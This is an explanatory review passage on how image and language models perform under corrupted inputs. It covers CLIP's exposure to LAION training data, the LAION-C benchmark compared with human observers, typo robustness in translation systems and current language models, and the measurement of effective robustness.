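One way to measure the effect of exposure is to remove the relevant pictures from the training data and retrain the model. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for several test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories. Sketches are a change of style, not a corruption, but training on web data undermines both kinds of test in the same way.

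CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no similar picture in LAION and up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate there. This alone doesn't show that the matches helped, because objects that people often draw may also be easier to recognise. So for each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch. They measured similarity with the features of another CLIP network. In total, they deleted 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures.

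After retraining without the close matches, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained on ImageNet alone, with similar accuracy on photographs, would reach about 14%. Deleting the close matches therefore removed only about a seventh of CLIP's 36-point advantage, and the researchers concluded that close matches could not explain most of it.

However, this method deletes individual pictures, and the training data may still contain others in the same style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of the data that the earlier study had filtered for six test sets at once, and found that at least 6.4% of its pictures were still renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. A model can learn from sketches of cats how sketches differ from photographs, which may help it recognise a sketch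 of a dog.

The second study therefore filtered by style. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. With the classifiers set to 98% precision, they obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, since some images labelled as renditions were photographs. The table gives the accuracy of three CLIP models, each trained on about 57 million pictures.

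| Training data | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The model was slightly more accurate than the others on photographs, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker model. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, which makes it less likely that a larger collection of photographs would close the gap. The classifiers probably missed some renditions, so the true effect could be a little larger.

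Neither study filtered out blurred or noisy pictures, so the size of the effect on corruptions is unknown. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for other kinds of test data, but they acknowledge that some kinds are hard to define precisely enough for a classifier. Blur is probably one of them, because many sharp photographs have a soft background.

Even a small share of corrupted pictures in the training data might matter. By the classifiers' estimates, only 8 to 14% of the random LAION sample were renditions, yet the model trained on it did almost as well on renditions as the model whose training data had 23%. Mintun and colleagues' experiment with rare noisy pictures had a similar result.

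### Six artificial distortions

Another approach is to leave the training data alone and test on corruptions that the web is unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C for this purpose and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It has six distortions:

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of the picture with another picture of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short line segments, each in the average colour of the area it replaces.
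- Glitched shifts rectangular areas sideways and moves the colour channels out of line.
- Luminance checkerboard divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid and changes the brightness of the squares in a checkerboard pattern.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

Each distortion has five levels. The researchers applied every distortion at every level to 273 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 16 broad categories, producing 131,040 pictures. With so few categories, people could take the same test.

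They tested 58 image models on the full set. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on a sample of 48,000 pictures. The table gives some of the results as percentages, averaged over the five levels. Random guessing would score 6.25%. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers. ViT-H is another, trained on two billion LAION pictures and then on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

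| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Stickers | Geometric shapes | Luminance checkerboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 40.6 | 76.4 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| ViT-H | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 24.6 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 57.3 |
| ViT-H, trained on the distortions | 80.6 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 67.4 | 89.8 | 97.8 | 87.7 |
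| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Best human observer | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average human observer | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

### How unfamiliar is LAION-C?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. First, they searched LAION and easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. They do not report the same search for their own six distortions, so this shows only that ImageNet-C is familiar. Some of the new distortions probably exist on the web too. The glitch distortion, for instance, is based on a public program for making glitch art.

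Their second argument is that LAION-C is harder for models. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, accuracy levels off among the better models, while on LAION-C it still varies widely. But a test can be hard without being new, and much of this difficulty is deliberate. The researchers chose distortions that challenged current models, and set the highest level of distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

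LAION-C also seems harder than ImageNet-C for networks that never trained on web data. In the 2020 study by Rusak and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 39.2% on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 categories. The ResNet-50 in the table scored 19.9% on LAION-C, which has only 16 categories. The two networks were trained differently, but both benchmarks were about equally new to them, so exposure to web pictures cannot explain the gap.

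The third argument compares each benchmark with LAION directly, using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). A network converts every picture into a list of features, and the FID measures how far apart the features of two collections are. With a single feature, it would be

(μ_1 − μ_2)² + (σ_1 − σ_2)²,

where μ_1 and μ_2 are the two collections' means and σ_1 and σ_2 their standard deviations. The full version also takes into account how features vary together. With features from a CLIP-trained network, the distance to LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

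The FID is better evidence than difficulty because its calculation includes the web pictures themselves. However, it compares whole collections, so rare pictures barely affect it. If 1% of LAION-400M were mosaics, the mean and spread would barely change, but a model would have trained on four million of them. A search for the closest LAION picture to each distorted test picture, like the one in the 2023 sketch study, would be more informative.

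A model's training method can also make a distortion familiar. The two EVA models learned partly by predicting hidden parts of pictures, a method called masked image modelling. Li and colleagues suggest this may be why some models cope so well with stickers and geometric shapes, which hide most of the object. If so, these two distortions are not fully held out for the EVA models. The evidence is mixed, because BEiT-v2, which also trained on masked pictures, reached 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes, well below the ResNet-50.

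More web data does not guarantee a better score. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, averaged 47.1% on LAION-C, compared with 36.4% for one trained on two billion LAION images. The second network divides images into larger patches, which may account for some of the difference.

ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models more similarly than the exposure problem might suggest. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, the same model scores higher on both benchmarks in about 83% of pairs. Whatever makes a model good at ImageNet-C therefore tends to help with LAION-C's much stranger distortions. LAION-C is still useful for separating models whose ImageNet-C scores are nearly equal.

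### The fine-tuning control

Low scores on LAION-C would matter little if the distortions had erased the objects. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H further on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the network did not train on the test photographs. As the table shows, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

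Training on distorted pictures improved accuracy on distorted versions of new photographs, so the distortions must leave some information that distinguishes, for example, a dog from a boat. At the highest level of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so almost all of the difficulty there came from the network's lack of training on such pictures. On the hardest mosaics, accuracy rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so the network still misclassified more than half of them after training on mosaics. This is another reason not to treat difficulty as a measure of novelty.

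The large gains are also some indirect evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar. If the two billion LAION pictures had included enough with similar distortions, further training should have helped less. But the network was first trained to match pictures with captions, so it may not have learned all it could from those pictures about naming objects.

The network was trained and tested on the same six distortions, so its 87.7% average measures performance on corruptions it saw in training and does not show that it is robust in general. It could still fail on a seventh distortion, just as networks trained on one kind of noise in 2018 failed on another. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

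The scores after this training are better understood as a minimum for what is possible, because more careful training might extract more information. The researchers acknowledge this, although they describe the scores as an upper limit for ordinary models.

### People and models

Nineteen students took the test in a laboratory, and each classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in the 2017 study, and then had two seconds to choose a category. They could earn a bonus for high accuracy.

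The best models matched or beat the best human observers overall, but the result varied by distortion. On mosaics, the best observer scored 58.0%, higher than every model in the published results. On glitched pictures and vertical lines, the best observer and the best model were within three points of each other. The models' overall lead comes from the other three distortions. On geometric shapes, for example, EVA-G scored 81.0% and the best observer scored 40.4%.

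These differences may partly reflect how the comparison was set up. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people judged each one. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of about six people favours the models. But each student saw 300 pictures with the same distortion and could get used to it, which favours the students because the models stayed fixed.

High accuracy on stickers and geometric shapes may not mean that a model recognises the object better. These distortions hide over 60% of the object on average at the lowest level and more than 90% at the highest. Li and colleagues think that some models use what remains of the background. For example, a patch of water makes "fish" or "boat" a good guess even if neither is visible. The test counts a correct guess like this as a success, but a model that relies on water would fail on a boat on a trailer.

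To find out whether models and people fail on the same pictures, the researchers calculated error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which the two are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person is right on 60% of the pictures and a model on 70%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 42% and both wrong on 12%, so p_e is 0.54. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. A value of 1 would mean they fail on the same pictures.

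Consistency between models and people on LAION-C was no higher than about 0.45, similar to that of older models in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the newer models became more accurate without becoming more like people. The low values do not show how large the difference between models and people is. Each picture had only one human answer, so there was no way to calculate how consistent two people would have been with each other, and lapses of attention would lower that consistency too.

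GPT-4o and Gemini also made errors that are hard to imagine a person making. GPT-4o identified a mosaic of a piece of fruit as a butterfly, and explained that many of the small tiles showed butterflies. On images covered with stickers, both models tended to name what was on the stickers and miss the picture underneath.

In 2018, people clearly beat the best networks on most distortions. They still beat similar networks, with the average observer scoring 47.0% on LAION-C and the ResNet-50 19.9%. Large modern models have caught up, even on distortions that were probably rare in their training data, so human accuracy is no longer a reliable ceiling for judging whether a model is robust.

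### Tests of models in 2026

More recent results on ordinary corruptions are consistent with the idea that web training protects models against the corruptions found in its data, but they don't prove it. The vision-language models in *VLM-RobustBench* often scored well under severe noise and compression, but lost up to 34 points when the test changed a picture's resolution or geometry. Mild glass blur lowered their scores on everyday questions by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest level.

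Upside-down photographs are presumably rarer on the web than dark or compressed ones, so exposure during training could explain some of this pattern. But flipping a picture can change the correct answer to a question about position, and fine spatial detail may be harder for these models to process. A later version of the study covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini.

Researchers have also begun to use LAION-C for more than testing fixed models. For example, *Back to Source* (2026) applies the benchmark's six distortions in a study of test-time adaptation. LAION-C's images and code are public, so future web datasets may include them. Researchers will have to recheck whether the distortions are still unfamiliar to each new model.

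## Do language models show the same pattern?

Text models also lose accuracy when their input contains errors, and training on one kind of error often doesn't help with another. But the comparison with image models is inexact, because changing a single character can change what a text means, and because the web text that current language models train on already contains many errors.

A text corruption changes a text's wording or layout but should leave the correct answer the same. The most common kind is typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key ("reaspn" for "reason") or swapping two letters ("porblem"). Researchers also change the spacing or format of the prompt (the text given to the model), reword it, or add irrelevant sentences. They usually measure severity as the share of words altered.

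### How one misspelling changes the input

Most language models receive text as tokens rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser first divides the text into these tokens, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model has a learned set of numbers, called an embedding, for each token.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, give the example of a question in which "explains" becomes "expkains". Even if "explains" is a single token, "expkains" probably isn't, so the tokeniser has to split it into smaller pieces, perhaps "exp", "k" and "ains". Changing one letter would then give the model three tokens instead of one, and it would have to work out the word from these fragments and the context. In one of the study's mathematics problems, keyboard errors lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and the model's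 answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the question.

Altering a text without changing its meaning is harder than altering a picture without changing its label. A dog is still recognizable in light fog, but swapping two characters can turn "untied" into "united" or 15 into 51. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to check samples of its altered questions, and three experts to check the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the question kept all the information needed to answer it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) left numbers free of typing errors. Zhu and colleagues did not exclude numbers, which affects their results on mathematics.

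### Translation models trained on clean text

Belinkov and Bisk (2017) ran the early study closest to the image experiments, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They added errors to TED talks in French, German and Czech, then had translation systems trained on clean text translate them into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation.

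Swapping two neighbouring letters in every German word of four or more letters lowered the score of Nematus, a translation system that splits words into pieces, from 34.2 to 3.4. Replacing about 40% of the German words with real misspellings, collected from sources such as Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, lowered it to 10.7. A native German speaker easily translated a sentence with scrambled letters that the systems could not handle, though this was only one reader and one sentence.

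The researchers then trained charCNN, which builds each word from its letters, on different kinds of error. The table gives its BLEU scores for German.

| Training text | Clean | Swapped letters | Fully scrambled words | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Swapped letters | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Fully scrambled words | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
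| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on scrambled words also helped with swapped letters, a mild form of scrambling, but the reverse was not true. Training on keyboard errors did not help with natural ones. This resembles the 2018 result for images, in which networks trained on one kind of noise failed on another. Models trained on all three kinds of noise scored well on all three, but this left no held-out kind to test them on.

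Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors to see why training on artificial errors had not helped. About a third were sound-based misspellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were omitted letters, which none of the artificial errors included.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained models on text with random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps. They left 60% of the words clean and used natural errors only for testing. Natural errors in 39% of the German words lowered the BLEU score of the model trained on clean text by 21.7 points, to 12.5. Training with synthetic errors raised the score to 23.3, which recovered about half of that loss. It recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than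 one point.

Leaving deletions out of training lowered the German score from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps lowered it only to 23.1. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions teach the network to cope with letters in unexpected positions. Deletions may also help because many natural errors omit letters. Mintun and colleagues similarly found that image augmentation helped most with corruptions that resembled it.

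The benefit was much smaller when errors were rare. With 2.4% of the German words misspelt, training on noise raised the score only from 32.7 to 33.0. It also made little difference on French and English posts from Reddit, which contain slang, emoticons and abbreviations (such as "catho" for "catholique") that random changes to single letters do not produce.

### Typing errors in current models

Zhu and colleagues altered 10% of the words in four sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives average accuracy over the four sets.

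| Model | Clean (%) | Keyboard errors (%) | Swapped letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, without extended reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to keyboard errors than the older GPT-4o did, and it lost even more with extended reasoning. Adding fillers such as "um" barely changed accuracy. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy was 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with keyboard errors and 56.9% with swaps.

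Some of the accuracy loss on GSM8K probably comes from swaps that change the correct answer, rather than from model failures. All four smaller models lost more accuracy to swaps than to keyboard errors on GSM8K, but less on BoolQ. Swapped digits could explain this difference, because they produce a different but valid number. When a swap fell on a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. If a swap turns 15 into 51, a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. Such swaps aren't corruptions in the sense used here, which requires the correct answer to stay the same.

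Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by misspelling words but leaving the numbers intact. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families in 12 languages. With 40% of the words misspelt, the average mathematics score of the instruction-tuned Gemma models (those trained further to follow instructions) fell from about 48 to 33, so mathematics is sensitive to misspelt words as well as wrong numbers. Qwen's scores on judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed when 10% of the words were misspelt.

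Larger models were not always more robust. At a typo rate of 10%, the average score over all tasks fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. It fell by 5.7% for both the smallest and largest Qwen models.

### Changes to the rest of the prompt

Romanou and colleagues compared typing errors with other prompt changes on six multiple-choice tests. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the tests. Padding means adding characters such as quotation marks or blank lines at the start and end of the prompt. Added context includes emotional phrases and instructions to answer as a particular kind of person.

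| Model | Altered words or spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures overstate the effect of a typical change, because each comes from the worst change in its group. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only about 2% on MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects. Asking the model to write out its reasoning reduced its average loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

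Irrelevant sentences can also cause errors, especially in mathematics. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports this from earlier work and adds that telling a model to ignore irrelevant material can reduce the harm. Such an instruction cannot restore a word that a typing error has broken up.

### Does robustness follow from mastery?

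In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become robust on a task once they master it, so researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. These range from IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

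Each model answered each question under 24 conditions, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two levels of randomness in the model's output. The noise settings were no noise, replacing the spaces with another character such as a tab, and adding random characters at both ends. A model counts as robust on a question only if all 24 answers are the same, whether right or wrong. Its output consistency is the share of questions on which it is robust.

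For comparison, the researchers calculated how often a model would be consistent if its chance of being right were independent for each version. With an accuracy of p, all 24 answers would be right with probability

p²⁴,

which is about 48% for an accuracy of 97% but only 0.5% for an accuracy of 80%. On IMDB, accuracy was between 95% and 97% and consistency between 81% and 94%, well above this baseline of 33% to 54%. Across all the models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

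However, the baseline is easy to beat. A model that always got the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong would be consistent on at least 80%, compared with a baseline of 0.5%. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that some questions are reliably easier for a model than others. Very high accuracy also guarantees some consistency. If a model is 99% accurate on each version, it can get at most 24% of the questions wrong in at least one version, so at least 76% must be consistent.

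Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also conclude that the kind of perturbation matters little, because none of their settings explained more than about 0.5% of the variation in whether answers were correct. But most of that variation comes from differences in question difficulty. On RewardBench, a test of judging which of two answers is better, 0.5% of the variation corresponds to accuracies that typically differ from their average by about three points. The study also did not test typing errors. In Romanou and colleagues' results, the kind of perturbation matters a lot, since Qwen3-8B lost 16.5 points to padding but only 0.6 to paraphrasing.

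The conclusion holds only partly on hard tasks. GPQA had the lowest average accuracy (45%) and the lowest consistency, which fits the argument. But a model can also be robust but inaccurate. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed results from another benchmark, which measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of 14 models (4%) but the highest robustness, because it was nearly always wrong.

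Accuracy on a hard task can also stay steady while many individual answers change. *LANTERN* (2026) found that typing errors lowered the accuracy of small open models on MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA. When a model is close to guessing, a change to the prompt may turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse, as with the harmful flips and corrections in image tests.

On easier tasks, too, high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 averaged over 90% on clean questions but lost 9 points when they contained keyboard errors. High accuracy is therefore a reasonable sign that a model will handle mild rewording, but a poor guide to how it will handle typing errors.

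### Correcting the text or changing the tokens

Correcting the text first is one alternative to training on errors. Belinkov and Bisk ran text with natural errors through Google's spell-checker and then Google Translate. This raised the BLEU score for German from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text, but lowered the score for Czech from 12.3 to 11.2.

Zhu and colleagues had mixed results with current models. On BoolQ with keyboard errors, spell-checking recovered 30% of the accuracy Llama-3.1-8B had lost, but this was only three questions out of 100. With swapped letters, spell-checking made the results worse. Asking the model to correct the text itself recovered half of the lost accuracy on GSM8K with keyboard errors. On BoolQ with the same errors, it reduced accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage needed to answer the question.

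Models can often detect an error that they cannot correct. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", even though the prompt asked only for a multiple-choice answer. Zhu and colleagues built a tool that detected most corrupted words but restored the original only 67 to 70% of the time, and it did not reliably improve any model's accuracy. Spell-checkers also cannot detect transposed digits, such as 51 written for 15.

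The researchers also examined why partial repairs fail. Misspelt fragments draw some of a model's attention away from other words. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the clean prompt's attention pattern but left the misspelt tokens in place, its accuracy on GSM8K fell further. Restoring the original embeddings recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both the embeddings and the attention pattern recovered 71%. These percentages are imprecise because each test used 100 questions, but they suggest that correcting attention alone is not enough.

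*Robustness of Prompting* (2025) reports more success with correction. Its method generates examples of corrupted text and uses them to write prompts with instructions for correcting the model's input. If the test errors are the same types as those in the examples, the gains don't show whether the method works on held-out types.

Using letters instead of word pieces as input avoids the tokenisation problem, but it did not make the translation models robust. The natural errors cut the German score of char2char, which processes text letter by letter, from 30.0 to 12.7. Belinkov and Bisk also tried averaging the embeddings of a word's letters, so that their order made no difference. Scrambling then had no effect, but keyboard errors reduced the German score from 27.5 to 3.3. These systems had trained only on clean text, so all the errors were new to them. Zhu and colleagues recommend character-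 or byte-based input for current models but did not test it. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and a plain English letter takes up one.)

### Web text and the comparison with images

The translation experiments match the image experiments most closely, because the researchers knew which errors they had added to the training text and could keep others for testing. Current language models train on web text, where misspellings are common, so typing errors are not a held-out corruption for them. The same is true of blur and noise for image models trained on web pictures.

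Zhao and colleagues suggest that this exposure helps models handle realistic errors. They compared simulated human typos with typos that ignored the keyboard layout and with real edits from Wikipedia. With 70% of the words altered, Gemma-3-4B scored 38.8 on mathematics with the simulated human typos, 16.4 with the Wikipedia edits and 12.0 with the typos that ignored the keyboard layout. If exposure were the whole explanation, the model should have scored highest with the Wikipedia edits, since those are real. But some of these edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test the effect of exposure.

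A better test would remove misspelt text from the training data and retrain the model, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with sketches and paintings. Filtering text this way would be difficult because names, slang and foreign words can look like misspellings. Despite exposure to misspelt text in training, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 still lose accuracy when their input contains typing errors, perhaps because ordinary web pages rarely have a random error in one word out of ten.

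## Do scores on artificial corruptions predict failures in use?

Scores on artificial corruptions predict fairly well how models will compare on some real changes, such as natural blur, but poorly on others, such as photographs from another country. How often a deployed system fails also depends on how often each condition occurs, which no benchmark score includes.

Two studies from 2020 seem to disagree about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to unaltered photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that the two kinds of robustness were at most weakly related. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues) found augmentations that improved both. The two studies used different photographs and measured robustness differently.

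### Effective robustness

To separate robustness from general accuracy, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* defines effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted data beyond what the model's clean accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_clean(f)).

Here β(a) is the accuracy on the shifted data expected of a standard model with clean accuracy a. To estimate β, the researchers plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy for 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any robustness method. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, then fitted a line.

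The study gives an example of two models. Model A has 80% accuracy on clean data and 75% on shifted data, and model B has 90% and 76%. Suppose that standard models with the same clean accuracies reach 68% and 80% on the shifted data (these two figures are invented). Then

- ρ(A) = 75 − 68 = +7 points
- ρ(B) = 76 − 80 = −4 points.

Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but A has higher effective robustness because B does worse than its clean accuracy would predict. Someone choosing a model to use would still prefer B. Effective robustness is more useful for judging a training method, since a method that gives +7 effective robustness might produce a better model if applied to a stronger network.

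A method can give a network high effective robustness and still make it less accurate on shifted data. The researchers therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the difference in accuracy on shifted data between a network trained with the method and the same network trained without it. One of their tests scores a network by its worst answer across neighbouring, nearly identical video frames. On this test, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

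Measures based only on the fall in accuracy have a similar weakness. In Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero's study of medical images, the ABMIL network kept 96% of its clean score under corruption, the largest share of the four networks tested. But it had a lower clean score on most datasets, and its average rank on corrupted images was only third.

The main evidence against synthetic tests comes from ImageNetV2, a second ImageNet test set that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. People are about equally accurate on the two sets, but models are less accurate on the new one. Among nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

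These correlations are low partly because there was little to predict. Clean accuracy predicted the standard models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and even the best of the more accurate models exceeded that prediction by only about two points. Most of those had trained on far more data, though a network trained on 300 million pictures fell slightly below the prediction. ImageNetV2 also consists of ordinary photographs, so there is no obvious reason coping with noise or fog should help. The result shows that corruption scores do not measure robustness in general, but leaves open whether they predict performance on real noise and fog.

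Averaging over many corruptions also hides differences between them. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur was more closely related to robustness on new photographs than robustness to most other corruptions was. However, networks trained on either corruption had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. A corruption can therefore be useful for comparing models even if it is not useful for training them.

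### Real blur, artworks and French shops

Hendrycks and colleagues collected photographs that differed from the training data in known ways. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. A third set contains Google Street View images of shopfronts, with separate test sets for an older camera, earlier years and a different country.

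The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 networks. Simulated blur is the average over the four kinds in ImageNet-C.

| Training | Clean pictures (%) | Simulated blur (%) | Real blur (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Stylised pictures | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Ten times more labelled pictures | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
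| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Adversarial | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |

These networks ranked in almost the same order on simulated and real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix ranked first on both, even though it made slightly more errors on clean images than ordinary training, so higher clean accuracy cannot explain its advantage.

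The ranking carried over to real blur better than the size of the gain did. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error by 20 percentage points on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur, so a developer relying on the simulated figure would expect nearly three times the real improvement. Small differences in the real-blur column are also uncertain, because one percentage point is only ten photographs.

On shopfronts, augmentation hardly helped. The ordinary network's error rose from 27.2% on familiar data to 56.7% on shops in France. With AugMix it rose from 26.6% to 55.4%, and with DeepAugment from 30.5% to 59.1%. Using photographs from an older camera or earlier years made little difference to any network's error. On a set of clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint and zoom, the augmented networks' gains were mostly in line with their gains on familiar photographs.

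The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* also examines ImageNet-R and calculates an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. The studies still disagree, mainly about which photographs should count as a test of "real" robustness.

### Do gains transfer when the corruptions look alike?

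Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps when the real change, like simulated corruptions, affects texture and other small-scale image properties. This would explain why augmentation helped with blur and artworks but not with French architecture. Mintun and colleagues' results on synthetic corruptions are consistent with this, since augmentation helped most when it produced images similar to those with the test corruption. If this view is right, a gain on simulated fog should carry over to real fog if the two are sufficiently alike.

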